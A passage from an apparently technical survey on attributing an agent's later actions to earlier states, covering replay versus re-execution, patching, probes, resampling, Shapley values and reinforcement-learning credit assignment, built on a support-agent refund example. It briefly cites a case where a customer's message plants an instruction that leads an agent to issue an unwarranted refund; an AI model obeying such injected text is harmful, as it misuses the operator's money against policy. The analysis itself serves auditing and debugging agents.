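# Attributing Causes Across Time in Stateful Agents and Long Rollouts

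## What it means for an earlier state to cause a later action

Causal attribution across time is the attempt to find which earlier part of an agent's activity caused a later action. The problem arises with any stateful agent, meaning one whose next action depends on information carried over from earlier steps. Examples include game-playing networks with memory and language models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results.

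Suppose a customer asks a support agent built on a language model where their parcel is. At step 2, the agent opens the customer's file and finds an old staff note that reads "refund in full if late". It looks up the order, checks with the carrier, drafts a reply, and at step 9 calls the refund tool. The parcel is one day late, but company policy allows refunds only after two weeks. The sequence from the first message to the last action is called a rollout, or run, and someone now has to go through it to work out why the agent issued the refund.

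The money left at step 9, but *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls it a category error to blame such a step. In its very similar example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to refund, and the tool call only carries out a decision that the agent had made a step earlier. "Why did the refund happen?" can also mean several different questions.

### Three questions about one refund

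Another question is which earlier step changed the final outcome, such as whether the customer ends the day with money they should not have. Answering it requires changing a step and following the run through every later step to its end. Suppose a clerk reviews all refunds at step 11 and reverses the bad ones. Then the note caused the refund at step 9 but did not change the outcome.

A narrower question is which earlier input changed this particular action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, separate it from the search for failures, because an agent can act for a bad reason without anything going visibly wrong. In their illustration a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund straight away, because its memory holds earlier refunds that earned high ratings. The customer may well be pleased, and no error appears in the log. Their method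 feeds the history back to the model piece by piece and scores each piece by how much it raises the log-probability of the action:

gain of piece i = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i−1)

One consequence is that if the same information turns up twice, the first appearance will tend to collect most of the credit.

Even a single action can have several sources. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The choice to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the user's original request. Likewise, the note at step 2 may explain why the support agent issued a refund, but not where the order number came from. Liu and colleagues therefore make the auditor's question an input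 to their method. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) instead assigns every behaviour exactly one root cause, plus an ordered chain of any other contributors. This is easier to score, but the annotators must then implicitly decide which aspect of the action needs explaining.

The last question is which internal state carried the influence. The agent read the note at step 2 and acted at step 9, so something must have carried the information from one step to the other. Liu and colleagues state that tracing the visible history does not answer this question. The answer matters in practice because, if the agent wrote "customer is due a refund" in its working notes at step 5, deleting the original note at step 6 is too late to remove its influence.

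### Where the state lives

In a recurrent neural network, the hidden state carries information from earlier steps to later ones. It is a fixed-length list of numbers that the network updates at each step from its previous value and the new input: s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)). Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe this as a bottleneck because the network filters information as it arrives, before it is clear what will matter later. The bottleneck is convenient for experimenters because overwriting the whole hidden state at step 5 blocks all influence from steps 1 to 4, except through whatever the agent has already changed in the outside world.

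Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, carry state in a key-value cache. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer computes a key and a value, and the model stores both in the cache to avoid computing them again. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant positions and the values to retrieve what those positions hold. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that the cache is also an exact internal state in the sense of systems theory, because the old cache and the new token together determine the new cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes one step of the model in the same form as a recurrent network, (h(t), o(t)) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where h is the cache and o is the output vector of the current step.

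Unlike a recurrent state, a cache grows with each token and, in a standard model, the old entries stay where they are. Mozer and colleagues note that the transformer keeps its whole history and often doesn't select from it until it needs the information. This makes surgery harder, because by step 5 many later tokens have already drawn on the entries for "refund in full" and stored the results in their own keys and values. Overwriting the original entries may therefore leave several derived copies intact. Some models have both a cache and a recurrent state. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) studies models that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, and in one pair the recurrent states took up 148 MiB however long the prompt was.

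The third carrier is text that the agent reads again, such as its own written reasoning, a summary, or a file on disk. Mozer and colleagues explain that writing things down helps a transformer because information within the network flows only from shallow layers to deep ones. A conclusion that forms in a deep layer is therefore unavailable to the shallow layers at the next token. Once the model has written the conclusion out, those layers can process it as input. The model may still fail to use it. In one of their examples, a user asks Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number and answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model writes in its reasoning that it has chosen 42, but answers "lower" when the user guesses 42.

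Text can also restore information that an experimenter has removed from another carrier. For example, after an experimenter erases every trace of the note from the cache, the agent may reopen the customer's file at step 7 and read the note again.

### Four ways to get evidence

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's hidden state, such as whether the support agent's state at step 6 contains "a refund is due". The researcher collects many states with known labels, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations,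 because a flexible enough classifier can work out the information itself from features that have little to do with it.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity, then runs "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved values, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this for each component shows which ones handle the difference between the two landmarks. Copying activity from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. If the support agent read the note twice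 and either reading was enough to cause the refund, removing one reading would change nothing, but inserting one into a run without the note would produce the refund.

Steering changes the internal activity h to h + α·v, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activity in examples of one behaviour minus the average in examples of another. If adding v reliably changes what the model does, that is evidence that the direction has a causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may shift several features at once or work through pathways unrelated to the model's usual mechanism. It therefore seems better suited to finding out what effects a state can have than what effects it had in a particular run.

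Resampling repeats a step without changing the agent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different actions. Shah resamples a given step, lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats this many times to see how the outcomes are distributed. However, resampling step 3 also resamples steps 4 to 9, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter merely because the decisive one comes after it. Any rule for identifying the responsible step has to account for this.

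### Information the agent holds but may not use

Patching and steering change the agent's internal activity, while resampling redraws a step and continues the run from there. A probe cannot settle a causal question because it only reads the agent's internal activity and leaves the run unchanged. The probe is a separate classifier, and the agent's network may not use the same activations that the probe does.

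Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show the gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses, in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained small two-layer transformers on nested brackets of many types, where predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which opening bracket is still unmatched. Probes could decode the nesting depth from the network's activity, but erasing the depth directions had almost no effect on accuracy for distant bracket pairs. Cutting the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered that accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by only 0.014.

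With a language-model agent the picture is messier. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b walk through a grid drawn in text, with a key to collect and a locked door. From the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning they could predict fairly well how settled the choice of move was. Control was another matter:

- Steering towards a target move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size.
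- Replacing the entire 12-token state with the state from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, at the best layer they tested.
- Adding one sentence to the written reasoning, asserting that the runner-up move was correct, switched the preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more.

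In three cases that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked by a wall and then walked into it.

The network may still have used the internal information. Okcu and colleagues claim only that the edits they tried do not reliably control the action. This may be partly because they edited 12 tokens and left the cache for everything earlier in place. Sharma and colleagues found in further experiments that the depth and distance directions do help to compute where attention goes, even though erasing them from the main activity barely reduced performance. Barez and colleagues explain that a network may perform well after an erasure because it holds a second copy of the information or has another route to the same answer. Neither a successful probe nor a failed intervention is therefore enough to establish whether a network uses the information.

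### A memory of one number

The intervention time is the step at which the experimenter changes a state, an action or an observation. The outcome horizon is the number of steps between that change and the measurement of its effect. For example, if the experimenter removes the note at step 2 and measures the effect on the action at step 9, the horizon is seven steps.

Whether an earlier state appears to cause a later action can depend on how far ahead the effect is measured. In an experiment from *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping part of a model's internal state during its reasoning often changed which answer it mentioned next. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Saying that the state "controls the answer" would therefore be right about the next answer mentioned but badly misleading about the final one.

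The smallest possible memory shows how influence depends on the horizon. Let the whole state be one number that follows

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + x(t+1)

where x is the input and a is the fraction of the old value that the memory keeps. Now compare two runs with identical inputs, except that in one of them an experimenter adds 1 to h at some step. Subtract one run from the other and the inputs cancel. The difference is a after one step, a² after two, and aᵏ after k steps.

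| Value of a | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 117 |

In this model, a change at step 2 fades or grows in the same way as a change at step 200. That stops being true once the agent has to choose between actions. Suppose it issues a refund whenever h is above 1. With a = 0.9, a unit change shrinks to 0.005 after 50 steps, which usually makes no difference to the action. But if h would have been 0.998, the remaining 0.005 raises it to 1.003 and the agent issues the refund. With a = 1.1, the same unit change grows to 117 after 50 steps, but it has no effect on the action if h would already have been 300.

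As a rough illustration, suppose that without the intervention h is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2 when the agent chooses. A difference of 1 then flips the choice in half of all runs, a difference of 0.35 in about 17%, and a difference of 0.005 in 0.25%. The average influence over many runs fades smoothly, even though in any single run the choice either flips or doesn't. An experimenter with a few dozen runs would most likely see no effect at the longest horizon, but concluding that there is none would be wrong for the occasional run in which the old change flipped the choice.

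A flipped choice also breaks the assumption that the inputs stay identical. After a refund the customer writes a different reply, and the gap between the two runs then follows

gap(t+1) = a·gap(t) + (difference between the two inputs at t+1)

so it can grow again long after the original trace has faded. What the experimenter measures depends on how the run continues. Under replay, which holds all later recorded events fixed, the second term is zero. Under re-execution the agent and its environment respond afresh, and the result is the total effect, including everything that passes through later steps.

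The powers of a also appear in the training of recurrent networks, where they are known as vanishing and exploding gradients. Training requires computing how a small change in an early state would have altered a later error. Credit assignment, the task of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward, starts from the same calculation. In the one-number memory, this sensitivity over k steps is aᵏ. In a real network, it is a product of k matrices, one per step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proves that if every matrix multiplies the size of any change by at most η, for some η below 1, the contribution from k steps back is at most ηᵏ times the present one, so it shrinks exponentially with k. If changes in some direction grow at each step, the contribution can explode.

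Among later designs, the LSTM, a recurrent network with dedicated memory cells, keeps the factor close to 1 by storing information more directly, and attention avoids the long product by linking distant tokens to each other. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, study the same one-number memory and find that a difficulty remains even when nothing explodes. The parameter a acts at every step, and a long memory accumulates its effects. With independent inputs of unit variance, their formulas imply that raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average squared state about tenfold, from 5 to 50, but increases the average squared sensitivity of the state to a about 950-fold. Long memories are thus hard to train partly because small adjustments to the network change them so much.

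Pascanu and colleagues also describe a counterpart to the threshold inside a recurrent network. If left to run, the network may settle into one of several stable patterns, each reached from its own region of starting points. Two almost identical states on either side of a boundary between regions can end far apart, while differences between starting points within a region disappear. The gradient of the later state becomes very large close to such a boundary, which at least reveals that a small change could matter. The gradient of the refund rule doesn't reveal this. The action is the same everywhere below 1 and the same everywhere above it, so the gradient is zero on both sides, including at 0.998. Finding out whether the note changed the agent's choice requires making a change of realistic size, such as removing the note, and checking what the agent does at step 9.

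## Theory: how to define the effect of one step in a sequence

A shorter version of the support agent has four steps and a customer who is not owed a refund. Step 1 greets the customer and does not affect what follows. Step 2 decides whether to give a refund, and wrongly approves one with probability 0.2. Step 3 carries out that decision. Step 4 reviews any payment before the money leaves, and stops a wrong one with probability 0.4. The run fails if a wrong refund goes out, which happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of runs. In the recorded run, step 2 approved the refund and step 4 did not stop it.

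Suppose someone corrects the decision at step 2. Under replay, steps 3 and 4 stay as recorded, so the refund still goes out and the correction has no effect on the outcome. Under re-execution, the agent continues from the corrected decision, sends a polite refusal, and the run succeeds. "The effect of step 2" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the continuation, meaning everything that happens after the change.

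A step's effect also depends on how well the later steps work. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021), a paper on training agents by reward, points out that the expected reward after an action depends on how the agent behaves in every later state. If step 4 caught 90% of wrong refunds instead of 40%, the same mistake at step 2 would end in failure 10% of the time instead of 60%.

### Replay and re-execution

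*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) formalizes the difference between replay and re-execution. It covers training histories rather than runs of a finished agent. The question is how a learner would have turned out if one past experience had counted for less. Each experience updates the learner, which changes the data it collects next.

In Rege's simplest illustration, a learner picks an option, sees a reward, updates its policy and picks again. An analyst who reduces the weight of the first experience can either push the altered learner through the recorded second round or let it choose again. For small changes in the weight, Rege proves that

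effect under re-execution = average effect under replay + effect of the change in what happens next

The average is over the continuations that the unaltered learner might have produced from that point. With a fixed dataset, the later data do not depend on the learner, so the last term is zero and the two methods agree. They also nearly agree when the learner changes only slightly at each update.

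Otherwise replay can mislead badly. Rege constructs environments that agree on the probability of each continuation and on the replay result along it, but differ in the effect under re-execution. Replay shows how an altered learner would handle a given log, but not which log it would have met. The replay and re-execution effects can even have opposite signs. Rege's explanation is that a bad early result from the worse option can look harmful along the recorded log but help under re-execution, because it pushes the learner towards the better option before its next choice.

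The set-up of these theorems requires only a state that each interaction updates and that shapes the next interaction. An agent's memory seems to fit that description, although the theorems are not about language-model agents, whose weights usually stay fixed during a run. In the four-step run, the chance of failure is 0.6 with steps 1 and 2 as recorded, and correcting step 2 reduces it to 0. All of this reduction comes from the change in what happens next. The replay term is zero because a wrong refund that goes out is a failure whatever the agent decided earlier.

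Rege also defines a compromise that lets later steps respond for a limited number of rounds, then freezes how data are generated after that. The error is what the omitted responses would have contributed. In the four-step run, letting step 3 respond is enough to get the right answer.

### Total and direct effects

Research on time series makes a closely related distinction. Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, compare two versions of an action, a and a′, and measure an outcome Y some periods later. With one further action in between, the formulas are

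total effect = Y(a, next action after a) − Y(a′, next action after a′)

direct effect = Y(a, recorded next action) − Y(a′, recorded next action)

If the outcome comes before any further action, a step's total and direct effects are equal. They differ for step 2 because the total effect of correcting it is to prevent the failure, while the direct effect is zero.

A direct effect also depends on the values at which the experimenter fixes the later steps. Rambachan and Shephard (2019) point out in *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series* that a treatment's effect may depend on which treatments come after it. For example, changing step 3 from a refund to a refusal prevents the failure if step 4 approves everything, but makes no difference if step 4 would have stopped the refund anyway.

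Experimenters often edit the text that a language-model agent sees without changing the outside world. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) classifies the result as a direct effect, given the world as it is. To get the total effect, the experimenter has to branch off before the event or change the history and the world together. Otherwise the agent may face a situation that could never arise. For example, if someone deletes a refund from the agent's history after the payment has gone through, the agent sees no refund even though the money has been sent.

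We can also estimate how much of a step's total effect travels by each route. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have led to success with an estimated probability of 0.82. Of that 0.82, about 0.37 came through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and about 0.45 through the patient's condition.

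The routes can overlap, so testing each one separately and adding the results can count the same effect twice. Suppose a correction removes a wrong entry from a database and also makes a later check more careful, and either change alone would prevent the failure. Each route, tested separately, then shows the whole effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid the double counting by measuring one of the routes from the corrected run. In this example, they would restore the wrong entry, keep the check careful, and measure how much of the benefit disappears. None does, so the database route adds nothing to the total, and the effect is counted only once.

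### Transient and lasting effects

Even a total effect can depend on when it is measured. Making step 2 wrong instead of right raises the chance that a wrong refund is under way from 0 to 1 after step 3, but only from 0 to 0.6 after step 4. In the runs where the review works, the mistake's effect lasts only one step.

In *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual definition of "no effect" does not distinguish an effect that fades from one that lasts. In their simulated tumour, an intervention on day 10 removes 60% of the cells of one type. The cells then grow back along the same curve as before, ten days behind, and settle at the same final volume. The measured effect would be large soon after the intervention and eventually disappear.

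One proposal is to ask whether an intervention changed only a system's state or also its dynamics, meaning the rules by which one state leads to the next. If the path after the intervention could have occurred without it, from a different starting state or time, the dynamics are unchanged. An effect can last even when the dynamics are unchanged, because a change of state alone can sometimes move a system permanently to a different resting point.

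In the one-number memory, adding 1 to the stored value changes only the state, while changing the fraction that the memory keeps at each step changes the dynamics. For a language-model agent, deleting one message is more like changing the state. Rewriting a standing instruction that the agent reads at every step and never edits is more like changing the dynamics, because it affects how the agent responds to everything that comes later.

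### Why an irrelevant step can look causal

Suppose an experimenter doesn't know how the four steps work and resamples from each of them in turn.

| Resampling starts at | Steps kept as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | None | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Step 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.6 |
| Step 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.6 |

The recorded run failed, so resampling from the greeting at step 1 seems to lower the probability of failure from 1 to 0.12, the same drop as resampling from the decision. The new greeting contributes nothing to this drop, which comes from also resampling the decision, and a new decision is right four times out of five. Step 3 likewise appears to have an effect of 0.4, all of which comes from resampling step 4. Shah concludes that the size of such an effect cannot locate the cause by itself.

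The problem also affects yes-or-no tests. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, re-executes everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If the later steps vary as much as they do here, a test with three replacements would count the greeting as responsible 99.8% of the time.

### Sharing random numbers

One remedy is to redraw a step while keeping the random numbers used by later steps the same. Suppose steps 2 and 4 each draw a number between 0 and 1. Step 2 makes the wrong decision if its number is below 0.2, and step 4 misses a wrong refund if its number is below 0.6. In the recorded run, both numbers were below these thresholds. If we redraw the greeting in step 1 and keep both numbers, the decision is wrong again and the review misses it again, so the effect of step 1 is zero, as it should be. Redrawing only step 2's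 number gives a failure probability of 0.2, so the effect of step 2 is 0.8. Redrawing only step 4's number gives a failure probability of 0.6, so its effect is 0.4.

Sharing random numbers can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose a developer compares the present reviewer, which misses 60% of wrong refunds, with one that misses 50%. With independent draws, the difference between the two outcomes has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. If both reviewers use the same random number, their outcomes differ only when that number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.09. The developer then needs less than a fifth as many pairs of runs for the same precision.

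Sharing random numbers lowers the variance when the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states this condition for paired runs. Sharing is not guaranteed to help in general, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample. In the reviewer example, if the second reviewer missed refunds on high numbers instead of low ones, using the same number for both would raise the variance to 0.89.

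A language model's original and edited runs can also share random numbers. The sampler can add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses those numbers after an edit to see what the model would have written. The token at a given position changes only if the edit has made some alternative more likely relative to it.

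These random numbers are tied to positions in the text, so if the new reply has one extra word near the start, each later number applies to a different word. A number once used to choose between "refund" and "refuse" may now be used to choose between "your" and "the". Reusing the same numbers therefore no longer holds luck constant. Shah describes sharing them across diverging texts as hard and leaves it for future work.

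A partial solution is to tie each random number to a named event, such as "first lookup of this order", so that the number doesn't depend on the sequence of events. *Luck Is Not Skill* discusses this approach for the agent's environment. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* likewise shares the environment's randomness, including the responses of outside services, and leaves the model's word choice independent.

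A restored run can diverge from the live run if the snapshot omits the position in the stream of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. Their snapshots left out this position, and the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. Restoring the position removed every divergence.

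Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour but differ on what would have happened in a particular run. For example, a new greeting might leave step 4's number unchanged in one model of the refund agent and give step 4 a fresh number in another. Both models predict that step 4 misses 60% of wrong refunds with either greeting, but they differ on whether this particular miss would have happened again. Neither better engineering nor more runs can settle this, so choosing between the models requires an assumption.

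### Rules for naming the responsible step

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing a responsible step or dividing responsibility among steps. These rules give different results for the recorded run, mostly because they are suited to different practical questions.

| Rule | Result | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Step 2 | Which mistake should the agent not have made in the first place? |
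| Earliest step after which failure is inevitable | Step 4 | Where was the last chance to save the run? |
| Latest step whose resampling still changes the outcome | Step 4 | How late is it still worth trying again? |
| Rise in the probability of failure as each step is fixed | 0.48 to step 2, 0.40 to step 4 | When did the prospects get worse, and when was it time to restart? |
| Shapley value | 0.64 to step 2, 0.24 to step 4 | How should steps that caused the failure jointly share the responsibility? |

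Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have done this, and they choose the earliest such step. They assume an ideal continuation after the correction, adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness". A mistake can therefore count as decisive even if the real agent, after the correction, would probably have failed later for some other reason. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses essentially the same definition.

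The ideal continuation assumes that every later step is correct, so a run with a new greeting at step 1 would also succeed. This is the earlier problem with step 1 in another form. The rule excludes step 1 only because it is limited to mistakes, and someone has to judge which actions were mistakes.

By contrast, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the first step after which every feasible continuation fails. In this run that is step 4, because the review could still have stopped the refund after steps 2 and 3. They argue that if a later component is responsible for catching errors, the failure belongs to the point where it misses one. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the step that introduced the error, even when a later check misses it, so its answer is step 2. The two conventions give different labels for this run even if there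 is no disagreement about what happened in it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) avoids the choice by marking separate times for the decisive error, the loss of any chance of recovery and the first visible sign of trouble.

Shah solves the resampling problem by taking the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is step 4, the last step, where resampling lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.6. If "feasible" means having any chance at all, Chen and colleagues' rule must select the same step, because resampling can rescue a run only before failure becomes inevitable.

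In practice, the two can differ because Shah's rule depends on the number of samples. Suppose the review caught only 2% of wrong refunds. Failure would still not be inevitable until step 4, but 20 resamples would usually contain one rescue or none. That is too few to exclude zero, so the rule would most likely point to step 2.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, follow the agent's chance of success through the run. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the recorded history after step t. For the refund run, from the start to the end,

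V(0) = 0.88, V(1) = 0.88, V(2) = 0.40, V(3) = 0.40, V(4) = 0

The loss at step t is V(t−1) − V(t), which gives 0, 0.48, 0 and 0.40 for steps 1 to 4. The losses add up to 0.88, the chance of success at the start. The loss at step 1 is 0 because V(0) and V(1) both include a fresh draw of step 2, so the redrawing that misled the experimenter earlier cancels out.

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss decisive. Here that is step 2, but only by a small margin. If the review caught 45% of wrong refunds instead of 40%, the loss would be 0.44 at step 2 and 0.45 at step 4, so step 4 would be decisive. The curve seems more useful than the single step. For instance, after the wrong decision the agent has a 0.40 chance of success if it continues and 0.88 if it starts again, so it should restart at once if it has enough time left.

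### Shapley values

The figures 0.48 and 0.40 come from fixing the steps in the order in which they happened. Now fix step 4 first, so that the review approves whatever it receives, while step 2 remains open. The probability of failure rises from 0.12 to 0.20, a difference of 0.08. Fixing the wrong decision as well raises it to 1, a difference of 0.80. The Shapley value of a step is its average contribution over all possible orders:

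- step 2: (0.48 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.64
- step 4: (0.40 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.24

The shares again add up to 0.88. Simpler ways of ignoring the order give totals that are too high or too low. Redrawing only the step being measured, with the other held as recorded, gives effects of 0.80 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20. Holding only the step being measured and redrawing the other gives 0.48 and 0.08, which add up to 0.56. Shah uses Shapley values for this reason, and estimates them from a random sample of orders because the number of combinations of held and redrawn steps soon grows too large for an exact calculation. A run of 30 steps has over a billion such combinations.

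Step 2 gets the larger share because it did something unusual for this agent, while a miss at step 4 is normal. The larger share doesn't make step 2 the better step to repair, because making either step perfect would eliminate the failures, and halving either error rate would reduce them from 12% to 6% of runs.

The calculation also gives step 3 no credit, but this result depends on how one treats a step that only carries out an earlier decision. If the experimenter forces the refund call at step 3, the money goes out even when the agent decides against it at step 2. Steps 2, 3 and 4 then get 0.293 each. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, separate what each part of a system adds from what it inherits from earlier parts. Their approach gives step 3 no credit because the decision at step 2 completely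 determines it.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) has a rule that produces the same result. Its simulation keeps a recorded action only if the agent is in the same state as in the recorded run, and otherwise draws a new action from the agent's policy. If the decision at step 2 is changed, step 3 therefore sends a refusal. The shares are 0, 0.64, 0 and 0.24.

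However, this requires a way to tell when two states are the same. That is easy in the small simulated environments that Li and colleagues use, but a language-model agent's state normally includes its entire text history. If one word of the greeting changes, every later state is technically new and the simulation redraws every later step. If each redrawn step differs at least slightly in wording, the rule gives 0.34 each to steps 1 and 2, and 0.10 each to steps 3 and 4. The irrelevant greeting gets as much credit as the wrong decision, so someone first has to decide which differences in wording count as a different state.

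## Training experiments: giving credit to earlier actions

Anyone who trains an agent by reward has to assign credit to its actions in every run, including runs that nobody reads. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, and the training algorithm makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely. Often the only feedback is one number at the end of the run, such as 1 if the agent handled a customer's request correctly and 0 if it did not.

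This works poorly when runs are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When a single number scores the whole run, training discourages good actions in failed runs and encourages useless ones in successful runs. These mistakes average out, but slowly, because everything else in the run also affects the result. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it takes about 5,000 runs with the action and 5,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

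### Return, value and advantage

The return is the total reward from a given step onwards. The value V(s) of a state s is the average return from that state if the agent carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the average return if it first takes action a. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the four-step refund agent gets a reward of 1 for a successful run, the wrong approval at step 2 has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.88 = −0.48, which is the negative of Shen and colleagues' loss for that step. A correct refusal always leads to success, so its advantage is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

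Nobody knows these values in a realistic task, so training has to estimate them. A common approach is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the value of each state. Its temporal-difference error at step t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

where r(t) is the reward at that step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the critic had predicted.

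### Discounting and eligibility traces

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away counts for 0.82 of its full size. With γ = 0.9, it counts for only 0.12. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and reduces the noise from distant events, but it also makes a long-delayed effect look small.

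Eligibility traces determine how far back each new prediction error reaches. Every action leaves a trace that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γλ at each later step, where λ is another number between 0 and 1. When an error δ occurs, each earlier action receives δ times what remains of its trace. Generalised advantage estimation, a widely used method, computes the same sum looking forward from the action:

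A(t) ≈ δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the trace shrinks by a factor of 0.891 per step.

| Steps since the action | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining trace | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Zhang describes an agent that looks something up in its memory at turn 5, with no apparent purpose, and needs the information at turn 25. If the prediction error comes at turn 25, the lookup gets 10% of it, while a trivial formatting step at turn 24 gets 89%. The trace fades like a vanishing gradient, but the designer chose the rate of fading, which need not match how long the agent's own memory lasts.

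Over many runs, the critic can partly correct this. Once it has learned that runs containing the lookup tend to succeed, its prediction rises at turn 5, and the lookup then gets credit at full strength. For this to work, the critic must detect that the lookup matters 20 turns before it has any effect.

### Redistribution, hindsight and counterfactuals

Older work proposed several ways to avoid the dependence on delay. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, moves the reward to the steps where it becomes predictable. As Zhang describes it, a sequence model learns to predict the final return from the run so far, and the credit of a step is the change in that prediction:

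credit(t) = predicted return after step t − predicted return after step t−1

The credits add up to the last prediction minus the first, however long the run is. One weakness is that a prediction can rise because of something the agent didn't cause. If the agent opens a file and finds that the customer has an easy question, the predicted return goes up, and opening the file gets credit for the increase.

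Hindsight credit assignment, proposed by Harutyunyan and colleagues in the same year, starts from the outcome and looks back. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give its central quantity as a ratio of probabilities:

ratio = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took that action given how the run ended. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π equals P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s), which is how many times as likely the outcome is after this action as it is on average. In the refund example, every failed run contains a wrong approval, so h = 1, while π = 0.2, which gives a ratio of 5. The failure rates give the same ratio, since runs fail 60% of the time after a wrong approval and 12% of the time overall. For success, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.88, or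 about 0.45, and multiplying the value of 0.88 by this ratio recovers the Q of 0.40.

For the greeting, the ratio is 1 whatever the outcome, so it gets no credit or blame. The formula does not include the delay. The difficulty is estimating h, which requires another trained model in the original method.

Counterfactual credit compares what happened with what would have happened under a different action:

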